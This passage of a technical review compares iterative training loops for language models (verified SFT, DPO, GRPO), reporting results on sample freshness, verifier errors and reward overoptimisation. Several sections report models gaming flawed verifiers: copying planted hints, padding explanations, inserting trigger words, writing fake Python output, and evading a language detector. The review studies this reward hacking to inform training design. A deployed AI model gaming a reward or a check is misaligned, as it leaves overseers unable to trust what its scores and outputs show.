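| Qwen3 8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |

With the usual loss, accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points because clipping discarded more of the old samples as the model changed. Widening the permitted ratio from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 let the model learn from these samples again, but accuracy later collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to failing answers. Repeated updates made some tokens in these answers extremely unlikely. Training on the text after such a token damaged the model because that text followed an opening the model would almost never write.

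The modified loss keeps the wider range but drops a failing answer once any of its tokens has fallen below one ten-thousandth of its original probability. With this change, four draws matched or beat 1,024 draws on four of the five models, and total training time fell by about a third on average. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fixing the loss helped more than sampling hundreds of times more often, and a single draw gave 45.7%, only 2.3 points below the result with four.

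All of these scores are somewhat inflated because the team reported the checkpoint that did best on the test problems. Each draw also covered tens of thousands of prompts, while Chaudhry's RFT trained repeatedly on answers to 100 prompts or fewer. Old samples may do less harm when the model doesn't keep seeing the same few problems.

Theory gives the freshness view only partial support. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) proves that the way a developer draws pairs affects how fast DPO converges. With pairs drawn uniformly at random, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. With a mixture of random pairs and pairs chosen using the current model, the error is roughly squared at each step, so it could go from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001. The pairs chosen using the current model tend to contain one answer that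 is more likely under that model than under the reference model and one that is less likely.

However, Shi and colleagues group ordinary on-policy DPO with the slower method, so the proof supports a particular way of choosing pairs, not frequent sampling in general. It also assumes exact gradients and a finite reward difference between answers, which pass/fail labels don't provide.

### The case for working in rounds

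Fully online training needs software that switches constantly between generating answers, checking them and updating the model. A slow verifier leaves the graphics processors idle. *SPOGW* (2025), which trains models to design workflows, separates sampling from training partly because one stuck program or outside service can halt an entire online run. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses semi-online DPO for similar reasons. It generates and scores protein sequences in large batches, then trains on them for several steps.

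Working in rounds also often takes less compute than online training. In Chaudhry's experiment, training on the curated prompts took 25.1 processor-hours for the three GRPO runs and 8.0 for the three runs of repeated RFT, not counting the initial samples that the RFT runs shared. DPO-VP came close to reinforcement learning on maths with much less hardware. The extra compute for online training may also bring little improvement once a model has had good supervised training, as with the access policies in *RAISE*.

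Working in rounds also lets a developer inspect the data, and correct the verifier if necessary, before the model trains on it, an advantage Gulcehre and colleagues saw in ReST. An online run can pause for held-out tests, but by then the model has already trained on any bad verdicts. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), for example, a model judged its own answers during online training, and its accuracy at following instructions fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps while its measured reward rose.

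## The case that the verifier sets the outcome

Dash and colleagues' model judged its own answers and rewarded ones it should have rejected, even though it trained on fresh samples. Some researchers see this as an extreme case of the verifier's influence on every loop. In their view, SFT, DPO and GRPO all make accepted answers more likely, so the verifier determines what the model learns and the choice of method mainly affects how fast it learns. If they are right, a developer will usually gain more from a week of improving the verifier than from a week of comparing losses.

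The theory of exact training supports the view that the verifier sets the outcome. If SFT fits its target perfectly, it keeps right answers and wrongly accepted ones in their original ratio, and the objective behind DPO has almost the same solution.

### Measured and true scores

The verifier gives the measured score. The true score is the answers' actual quality, which a developer can rarely observe during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked both by replacing human judgement with a trained scorer of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimised a language model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against one of the smaller scorers.

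They optimised in two ways. Best-of-N samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest measured score, without any training. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With both, the true score rose at first, peaked and then fell, even as the measured score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in true score followed these formulas:

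best-of-N: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d).

Both constants depend on the scorer and the method. Roughly, α reflects how much early optimisation helps, and β reflects how strongly the scorer's errors lower the true score later. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

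The best-of-N formula suggests that a loop with a numerical scorer can over-optimise over several rounds, even when each round is mild. Choosing the best of N answers shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16. If a model learned to imitate its best-of-16 answers exactly, a second round would be equivalent to taking the best of 256 original answers, and a third the best of 4,096. After three rounds, the KL divergence from the original distribution would be 7.3.

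Larger scorers and more preference data both raised the true score, although scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered much less. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence, so there was no sign that smaller models over-optimise less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods.

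Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, provide one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, K or log M. In their model, true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The gain then cannot exceed

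σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K limit applies because a model that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best answers. The M limit applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt. The data contains no information about the rest, so a model can at best pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

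Suppose p is 0.01. With 30,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 6.4, so increasing the KL divergence much above 6.4 brings no further guaranteed benefit and risks over-optimisation. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this limit to 8.7 but increases the maximum gain by only 17%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by treating a 70-billion-parameter scorer as the truth and training scorers of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The rule explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results, and growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted significantly worse. This implies that, for a developer whose verifier is a trained scorer, more preference data of the same kind soon stops helping much.

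### Hard prompts supply the worst data

With a pass/fail verifier, a short formula gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let a be the model's true success rate on a prompt and e the verifier's false-positive rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer. Assume that it accepts every right answer. Out of all the model's answers, a fraction a is right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − a)e is wrong and accepted. The wrong share of the accepted answers is therefore

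(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e).

| True success rate, a | Wrong share at e = 0.1 | Wrong share at e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 19% | 2% |
| 10% | 47% | 8% |
| 2% | 83% | 33% |

As with the MATH-500 judge, the damage is greatest on hard prompts. At a 2% success rate, a verifier that accepts only 1% of wrong answers produces data that is one-third wrong. If the verifier also rejected some right answers, the share of wrong data would be higher.

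The number of samples per prompt, N, affects which prompts enter the training set, even though it isn't in the formula. At e = 0.1, a prompt with a 30% success rate has a pass rate of 37%. It yields at least one accepted answer 60% of the time with two samples and almost always with 16. A prompt with a 2% success rate has a pass rate of 11.8%, and its chance of yielding at least one accepted answer rises from 22% with two samples to 87% with 16. Drawing more samples therefore adds mostly hard prompts, whose accepted answers are mostly wrong.

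### Repairing failures instead of drawing more samples

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument against the common practice of sampling 8 or 16 answers per problem for iterative DPO. It proves that, if the false-positive rate is the same on every problem, the expected share of wrong answers rises with the number of attempts needed for the first pass.

Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each maths problem, and a script accepted those whose final answers matched the reference answer. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a fail, then took 100 accepted solutions from each group. Three mathematicians with PhDs checked these by hand without knowing which group each came from. They found that 28% of the solutions were wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49%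 for those that took five to eight.

These shares are surprisingly high, since scripts that compare final answers rarely accept a wrong one. Most of the rejected solutions probably reached the right answer through bad reasoning. The language models that repeated the check were told to treat unsupported answers as failures, and the paper's examples include solutions that drift into nonsense before stating the expected number. These models were much more lenient than the mathematicians. Qwen2.5-72B found only 12.6% of solutions wrong in the hardest group, so a developer who audits a loop with a language model may greatly underestimate the loop's errors.

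The share of passes that were wrong also rose less than a fixed false-positive rate would suggest. If about half the attempts in the easiest group passed and 28% of those passes were wrong, the false-positive rate was about 22%. At that rate, wrong answers alone would pass about once in five attempts, and nearly all the passes in the hardest group would be wrong. The actual share was about half, perhaps because harder problems are also harder to answer correctly by luck.

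Rao and colleagues' second objection to large N applies even with a perfect verifier. Learning from rare successes requires a larger change to the model, as it does in verified SFT. In their experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the trained model's KL divergence from the reference was 2.3 times as large with N = 16 as with N = 2.

Their alternative, PACE, samples only two solutions per problem. If one is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary preference pair, and if both are right, PACE skips the problem. If both are wrong, PACE gives the model one of its failed attempts and the correct answer, and the model writes a corrected solution. PACE then removes the final answer from this solution and has the model complete it from the reasoning alone. If the model reaches the correct answer, the corrected solution becomes the chosen response in a DPO pair, and the failed attempt to which the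 model assigns the higher probability becomes the rejected one. STaR also used the correct answer as a hint, but it did not test whether the reasoning led to the answer in this way.

The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests after four rounds, each with 40,000 problems.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 55.2% |
| DPO, N = 2 | 21.7% | 56.7% |
| DPO, N = 4 | 21.1% | 57.5% |
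| DPO, N = 8 | 20.6% | 57.3% |
| DPO, N = 16 | 20.7% | 57.8% |
| PACE | 22.2% | 57.5% |

On Llama, more samples produced three times as many training pairs but slightly lower accuracy. With N = 16, accuracy fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth, while PACE's rose from 19.8% to 22.2%. On Qwen, more samples helped a little, and PACE only matched the ordinary method. PACE's clearest benefit was speed, as it needed about a fifth of the processing time of N = 16 on both models.

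The results are only modest evidence that verifier errors caused the decline on Llama. When Rao and colleagues limited every method to 5,000 pairs, accuracy was 21.3% with N = 2 and 21.4% with N = 16. If the additional pairs were much worse, training on a random selection from the N = 16 data should also have given lower accuracy. PACE reached 21.9% under the same limit.

One of PACE's ablations suggests that the loss matters. SFT on PACE's corrected solutions alone left Llama at 11.0%, half the score of PACE with DPO and well below the untrained model. SFT on checked solutions rarely does this much damage, so the settings of that run may be partly responsible. Still, no change to how PACE selected or checked its data lowered the score by more than 4.2 points.

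The most direct test of verifier errors replaced 20% of the correct answers in the answer key with "0". The verifier then rejected correct solutions to those problems and accepted solutions ending in "0".

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 4 | Corrupted problems with a solution matching "0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, N = 2 | 20.0% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| DPO, N = 16 | 19.5% | 19.1% | 28.1% |
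| PACE | 18.3% | 20.4% | 4.9% |

With 16 samples, the model found an answer matching the false key more than six times as often as with two, which is consistent with the argument. Accuracy in this run peaked at 20.8% in the third round, then fell. PACE was the only method still improving in the fourth round, partly because its check rejected many "corrected" solutions whose reasoning didn't lead to "0".

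However, the number of accepted errors doesn't predict the outcome on its own, since the run with the fewest false matches did worst. Rao and colleagues blame a lack of training data for the collapse with N = 2, but corruption reduced the number of pairs by only 12%, from 4,221 to 3,722, and the same method reached 21.7% with a clean key.

### When accepted errors take over

Real training doesn't always preserve the ratio of correct answers to wrongly accepted ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) found this with reinforcement learning in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2-0.5B to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules. An answer was correct only if all 12 resulting digits were right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt included a hint in which the last two digits were right but the others contained errors, so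 the model could pass by copying the hint.

Before GRPO, SFT had taught the model to produce a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and failing answers. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, with just 320 sampled answers in total, the acceptance rate on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. If training had only removed the failing answers and kept the ratio of correct solutions to copied hints, correctness would have risen to 44%.

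Moya and colleagues explain how wrong answers can displace right ones that earn the same reward. Each update reinforces both correct answers and wrongly accepted ones, in proportion to how common they are. As wrongly accepted answers become more common, they contribute more to the update, which can make them more common still. Their share can also grow because right and wrong answers depend on the same weights, so a change that favours correct answers over failing ones may favour wrongly accepted answers even more. The shared weights can also have the opposite effect and limit these errors.

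In a simulation with a much simpler model, the outcome depended heavily on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. Correctness improved when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout the recorded period when it was half. The language model started at 56%. The language model experiment was also designed to make cheating easy, since every prompt contained a hint and the SFT examples showed the model copying it. It therefore shows that such a collapse is possible, but not how often it happens.

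Training records alone can't reveal this problem. Training never uses the true labels, so the prompts, answers, scores and weight updates would have been exactly the same if every accepted answer had been correct. Distinguishing a successful run from a collapse therefore requires outside information about which answers are correct.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) investigated when errors keep their old share and when they spread. They also used reinforcement learning, but on a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of every possible answer. It solved 64 multiplication problems with single-digit factors. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers kept the number of errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

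Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training reduced the wrong share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the wrong share was 16% after training, with wide variation between runs, and accuracy was 84.0%. The contrast was much greater with GRPO, where the wrong share fell by 10 points in the first case and rose by 66 in the second.

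This happens because all the problems share the same weights. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts "47" on one problem. Training on that problem makes "47" more likely on every problem, but whenever the model writes "47" on one of the other 63, the verifier rejects it and training makes it less likely. The rejections usually outweigh the wrong acceptance. If the verifier accepts "47" on every problem, there are no rejections to counteract the error. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

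They derive an approximate rule for the turning point. A wrong answer tends to spread when the share of its probability that falls on problems where the verifier accepts it exceeds the model's overall pass rate. Since the pass rate rises during training, an error can spread early and become less common later. This may help reconcile conflicting results on language models. Li and colleagues suggest that the errors in Zhang's leaky unit tests differed from task to task and so had little chance to spread, though nobody has measured this.

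Two fixes to the verifier removed the same number of errors but had very different effects on accuracy. Accuracy was 98.7% after the fix that removed a wrong answer the verifier had accepted for every problem, and 90.9% after the fix that removed errors specific to individual problems. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points.

The same experiments also show that the verifier alone does not determine the outcome. With the Adam optimiser at its two highest learning rates, even errors that the verifier accepted on a single problem spread in all ten runs. At lower learning rates, training with the same verifier suppressed those errors.

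### Verifiers that are too generous

Some verifier errors are easier to exploit than others. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of faulty verifier on a task where the true score could be calculated exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request, citing the features that mattered, such as the tool or the user's role. A program identified the features that determined each decision, and the true score rewarded explanations for citing those features and no others.

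After initial SFT, the model scored 0.731. The team then trained it for 150 steps with reinforcement learning, using a simplified form of GRPO.

| Verifier used in training | Final measured score | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | same as true score | 0.871 |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Checks only whether the explanation includes the relevant features | 0.974 | 0.692 |
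| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The second and third verifiers don't penalise irrelevant features, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features when three determined the decision. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because the model almost always stated the decision correctly. The answers in a group usually all got full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

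Other faults did less harm. A verifier that couldn't tell some closely related features apart still brought the true score to between 0.81 and 0.84, and a language model acting as judge caused no clear damage either. Random errors in detecting which features the model had cited weakened the training signal without producing padding.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. At the same rate of such mistakes, verifiers that scored explanations too high did 2.3 times as much harm as those that scored them too low. The direction of this difference was the same in further experiments, but its size was uncertain. The results were more consistent for the verifier that checked whether the cited features were enough. It did harm in all ten repeat runs, and in seven the harm exceeded two standard errors.

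### Why random errors do less damage

Other experiments seem to show that verifier errors hardly matter. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on short Python exercises and reversed some of the test results. With a reliable verifier, the model's average score on 90 validation problems was 0.890. The score stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of the results reversed, and was about two points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially only when they reversed 40% or more.

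In this experiment, each error reversed the results for a whole group of answers to one prompt. That turns every advantage A in the group into −A. If it happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) · A − p · A = (1 − 2p) · A.

At p = 0.2, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size, so the model learns the right things more slowly. The calculation ignores clipping, which complicates the relationship.

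Reversing whole groups is a relatively mild form of noise. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of results for individual answers or individual tests, the best scores were 0.864 and 0.854, compared with 0.900 without noise. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. In one run each, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Unlike random reversals, these judges probably made the same kinds of mistake repeatedly.

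The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. A systematic error depends on something about the prompt or the answer, such as a particular word or an untested case, so the model can learn to cause it. Suppose a model enters a loop of exact SFT rounds with 2% of its answers right, and the verifier accepts all of these and 10% of the wrong ones. If the errors are random, the verifier makes a new decision about each wrong answer in every round, but if they are systematic, it always accepts the same wrong answers.

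| Share of the model's answers that are right | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% |
| After round 1 | 17% | 17% |
| After round 2 | 67% | 17% |
| After round 3 | 95% | 17% |

When a verifier's errors are random, each round removes another 90% of the remaining wrong answers. Both verifiers start with the same error rate, so a single accuracy test would not distinguish them.

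Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about numerical scores. If a scorer's output were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising that output would raise the true score more slowly than the measured one, but would never lower it. If the noise and the true scores had equal variance, the true score would rise half as fast. In their experiments the true score eventually fell, so the scorers' errors can't have been only noise of this kind.

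*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors by training Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a variant of GRPO. A correct verifier raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random noise delayed the improvement but had little effect on final accuracy.

Systematic false positives were much more harmful. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and accuracy levelled off early. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word and mostly kept its sound reasoning, but accuracy again levelled off early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero as the model learned to write Python-like code and invent the output.

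The two words differ in what the model does when it uses them. Egashira and colleagues used the correct verifier to compare answers containing a given phrase with other answers to the same problem. Common phrases led to collapse if they were associated with worse answers and to a plateau if they were associated with better ones. Rare phrases associated with worse answers usually disappeared before they could do much harm.

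A verifier with a lower error rate could produce a worse result. The researchers tightened the verifier that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. The stricter verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

Systematic false negatives were less dangerous. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words, and both then improved at arithmetic. A model can still learn despite systematic false negatives if it can give right answers in a form the verifier accepts, but it can't learn from a class of problems where the verifier rejects every answer.

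All of these comparisons of random and systematic errors used reinforcement learning, in which the verifier keeps judging new answers. SFT and DPO may tolerate random errors less well because they often train on the same stored data several times. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts by chance stays in the training set until the next round, and the model can memorise it in the meantime.

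## Which loop gains more over repeated rounds

A fair comparison of training methods needs a verifier that rarely errs, because its errors can decide the outcome. Checking maths answers against an answer key comes close. With such a verifier, supporters of DPO expect training on failed answers to add a lot, while supporters of verified SFT expect little benefit. Researchers who emphasise fresh samples or the verifier expect the two methods to produce similar results, provided both draw new samples equally often.

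### Three loops on four benchmarks

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) is the broadest direct comparison and one of the oldest. It tested three kinds of loop on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Every loop began with a round of SFT on the benchmark's own solutions. In each later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers to every training problem and a script checked them. One loop then trained on the passing answers with SFT, one trained on pairs with DPO, and one alternated between the two methods.

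The table gives each loop's best accuracy over all rounds. Coverage is the researchers' estimate of how many answers sampled from the first-round model are correct.

| Model | Task | Coverage | After round 1 | SFT | DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | CommonsenseQA | 0.828 | 65.4% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| | GSM8K | 0.398 | 41.6% | 53.9% | 48.5% | 52.9% |
| | MATH | 0.167 | 5.9% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
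| | MBPP | 0.539 | 19.0% | 21.4% | 23.6% | 22.0% |
| Mistral 7B | CommonsenseQA | 0.875 | 73.4% | 77.8% | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| | GSM8K | 0.627 | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| | MATH | 0.143 | 11.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| | MBPP | 0.629 | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.825 | 75.4% | 78.1% | 79.0% | 80.5% |
| | GSM8K | 0.802 | 66.4% | 69.1% | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| | MATH | 0.281 | 15.3% | 18.7% | 15.7% | 17.7% |
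| | MBPP | 0.545 | 44.2% | 44.8% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

Every loop improved on the first-round model in all twelve cases. The average gain was 4.1 points for SFT, 4.4 for DPO and 5.4 for the alternating loop. DPO beat SFT in eight cases, and the alternating loop beat SFT in nine. Gains levelled off after four or five rounds, and accuracy then sometimes slipped a little.

Many of the differences are too small to mean much. On MBPP's Python exercises, DPO beats SFT by 6 to 11 programs out of 500. Wu and colleagues also picked each loop's best round by its accuracy on the test problems, which inflates all the gains somewhat.

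The loops drew the same number of samples per problem, but each SFT round made three passes through the data, while each DPO round made one, with a learning rate five to ten times lower. DPO usually needs a lower rate, so this may be reasonable, but other settings could reverse the results where the loops were close.

The alternating loop may be ahead because the SFT after each round of DPO restores some of the probability that correct answers can lose during DPO. The DPO in these experiments had no SFT term to keep correct answers from becoming less likely along with the wrong ones.

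### Choosing a method by coverage

Wu and colleagues looked for a pattern in when each loop did best and proposed a rule based on coverage. Under this rule, DPO or the alternating loop does best when coverage is above 0.5, and SFT does best when it is lower. A developer could measure coverage after the first round and use it to choose the method for the remaining rounds.

Mistral 7B on MATH is an exception to the rule. Its coverage was only 0.143, yet the alternating loop reached 17.6% and SFT 15.4%. If we compare only SFT with DPO, the rule holds in all twelve cases, although SFT's lead on Mistral's MATH score is just 0.12 points. The researchers call the rule preliminary, and they derived it from these same twelve cases, so the fit is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

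The coverage figures are also hard to interpret. The formula takes the share of correct answers among 50 samples for each test problem, then averages these shares across problems. At a temperature of 0.75, the result should be close to the model's accuracy at temperature 0, and usually slightly lower. For Llama 2 on MBPP, however, coverage is 0.539 and accuracy is 19.0%. Coverage is higher than accuracy in eleven of the twelve cases.

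The paper's appendix doesn't resolve this, because it describes the dataset behind the measure as a training set in one place and a test set in another. If the samples came from training problems, coverage would be high because the model had just been trained on the solutions. But for Llama 2 on GSM8K, coverage is slightly below test accuracy. That result also rules out the figures being pass@50, which would be far higher than the accuracy of a single answer.

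A developer who can't reproduce the coverage figures might use ordinary accuracy instead, with the same 50% cutoff. This rule correctly predicts the better of SFT and DPO in nine of the twelve cases but is wrong on all three MBPP results. In the 70-billion-parameter experiments by Pang and colleagues, it correctly predicts that plain DPO does better on science questions and SFT on MATH, but wrongly predicts that plain DPO does better on GSM8K.

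There is reason to expect something like this rule on easy tasks, because DPO needs failures, which keeps its training data focused on problems the model hasn't mastered. On hard tasks, SFT's advantage may come from likelihood displacement. Plain DPO also brought no gain on MATH in Pang and colleagues' experiments, but DPO with an added SFT term did. A shortage of DPO pairs can't explain the advantage, because with 50 samples even a problem with a 10% pass rate almost always yields both a pass and a failure.

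### A newer comparison with an equal sampling budget

*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared a ReST-EM loop with DPO with an SFT term. The tasks were GSM8K and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and the models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model first learned from 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then trained for three rounds on its own answers to the remaining problems, with 10 samples per problem in each round. An answer key served as the verifier.

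| Training | MedQA, 1.5B | MedQA, 3B | MedQA, 7B | GSM8K, 1.5B | GSM8K, 3B | GSM8K, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 38.1% | 49.0% | 62.5% | 64.0% | 77.2% | 83.9% |
| SFT, one round of 30 samples | 42.4% | 54.6% | 64.9% | 71.2% | 83.6% | 87.9% |
| SFT, three rounds of 10 | 45.5% | 56.5% | 65.3% | 75.1% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| DPO with SFT term, three rounds of 10 | 43.9% | 49.1% | 60.6% | 75.4% | 87.2% | 91.9% |

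SFT outperformed DPO on MedQA at every model size, by up to 7.4 points. DPO did better on GSM8K at every size, but by at most 1.9 points. Averaged over the six comparisons, SFT reached 69.7% and DPO 68.0%. A rule based on starting accuracy correctly predicts the better method in five of the six. The exception is the 7-billion-parameter model on MedQA, which started above 60% and still did better with SFT.

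That model got worse with each round of DPO, going from 64.3% to 63.2% and then 60.6%, which is below its score before the loop. DPO may not be the only cause. The SFT loop retrained the original model every round and always included the 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions. The DPO loop did not add those solutions, and it continued from its previous weights, so any damage from one round carried over to the next.

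Repeated rounds clearly helped SFT. A single round with 30 samples per problem averaged 67.4%, barely above the 67.2% from one round of 10. Spreading the 30 samples over three rounds added 2.3 points. This is stronger evidence for drawing fresh samples each round than the small difference Singh and colleagues found on MATH. GRPO, which samples far more often, averaged 69.2% on the same tasks, so sampling more often than once per round brought no visible benefit here.

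DPO overtook SFT when Zhong and colleagues improved the training data. Their method, HSIR, first searches failed solutions for a step that already states the right answer. It cuts the solution off there and asks the model to answer at once, which turns some failures on hard problems into successes. It then discards correct solutions whose steps are too repetitive, judging by how similar the model's internal representations of the steps are. With this data, the SFT loop averaged 71.3% and the DPO loop 73.4%, and DPO led in all six columns of the results table. The new data raised DPO's average by 5.4 points, more than three times the original gap between the methods.

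These results make it hard to draw conclusions from a single comparison that uses one recipe for choosing data. In the RAFT experiments by Xiong and colleagues, for example, iterative DPO finished 3.5 points behind verified SFT with fresh samples on average. Nearly all of that gap came from one of the three tests, Minerva Math, where DPO scored 31.2% and SFT 40.8%. The methods were within 1.4 points of each other on the other two tests.

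### What DPO adds after SFT

Many developers use DPO as a second stage after SFT. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured what this stage contributes, using Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models learned to solve reasoning problems with Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. A model translates the problem into constraints, runs Z3, reads the result, and revises its translation until it is ready to answer.

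The training data came from a larger model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, which attempted each of about 3,000 problems at least three times. A script accepted an attempt if the final answer was right and Z3 had returned a verdict on a program that was neither trivial nor unrelated to the problem. SFT used the 10,785 accepted attempts. DPO then started from the last SFT checkpoint, which also served as the reference model, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected attempts. Some rejected attempts had the right answer but weak support from the solver.

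The table covers 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each.

| Model | Training | Accuracy per attempt | At least one of four right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| | SFT | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| | SFT, then DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| 9B | None | 94.8% | 99.4% | 85.8% |
| | SFT | 97.2% | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| | SFT, then DPO | 97.7% | 99.8% | 93.4% |
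| 27B | None | 99.1% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| | SFT | 98.9% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| | SFT, then DPO | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.6% |

SFT produced most of the improvement in the two smaller models. DPO added at most one point to accuracy per attempt, but 1.1 to 2.5 points to the share of problems with four right answers. It had a larger effect on solution quality, raising the share of attempts with a right answer and meaningful support from Z3 by another 3.6 to 5.0 points, averaged over benchmarks. The models also needed fewer solver calls. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 4.1 per attempt to 2.8 after SFT and 2.5 after DPO.

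Some of DPO's contribution may come from additional training. When Ganguly and colleagues replaced the DPO stage with more SFT using the same amount of compute, the 4-billion-parameter model was just as consistent. On five hard benchmarks, it got all four answers right on 44.0% of problems, compared with 43.9% after DPO and 40.9% after the original SFT. DPO still led slightly in accuracy per attempt (60.3% against 59.1%) and in problems solved at least once (71.8% against 70.0%). The reported gains in solution quality are relative to the shorter SFT run, so additional training could explain part of them too.

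Another weakness of the quality measure is that its test for whether a program is related to the problem also helped select the training data. A program passes if it contains enough words from the problem, so the models may have learned to pass the test as well as to write better programs. The researchers still found an improvement when they ignored comments in the code, where a model could most easily insert the right words.

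This was a single pass over another model's attempts, so it provides little evidence about repeated rounds. It does suggest that DPO is likely to make a good SFT model steadier and tidier, and that developers should try a longer SFT run before attributing any improvement to the preference pairs.

### A comparison at GPT-2 scale

The choice of loss seems to matter even less for the smallest models. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. In each DPO pair, the chosen answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was the wrong one.

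| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Best SFT | 89.87% | 87.70% |
| Best SFT, then DPO | 90.05% | 88.48% |

Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.2 points, while adding DPO raised it by 0.2 to 0.8 points. DPO without SFT reached 89.46% accuracy with full fine-tuning. LoRA did not save time, because the model was so small that memory never limited training speed.

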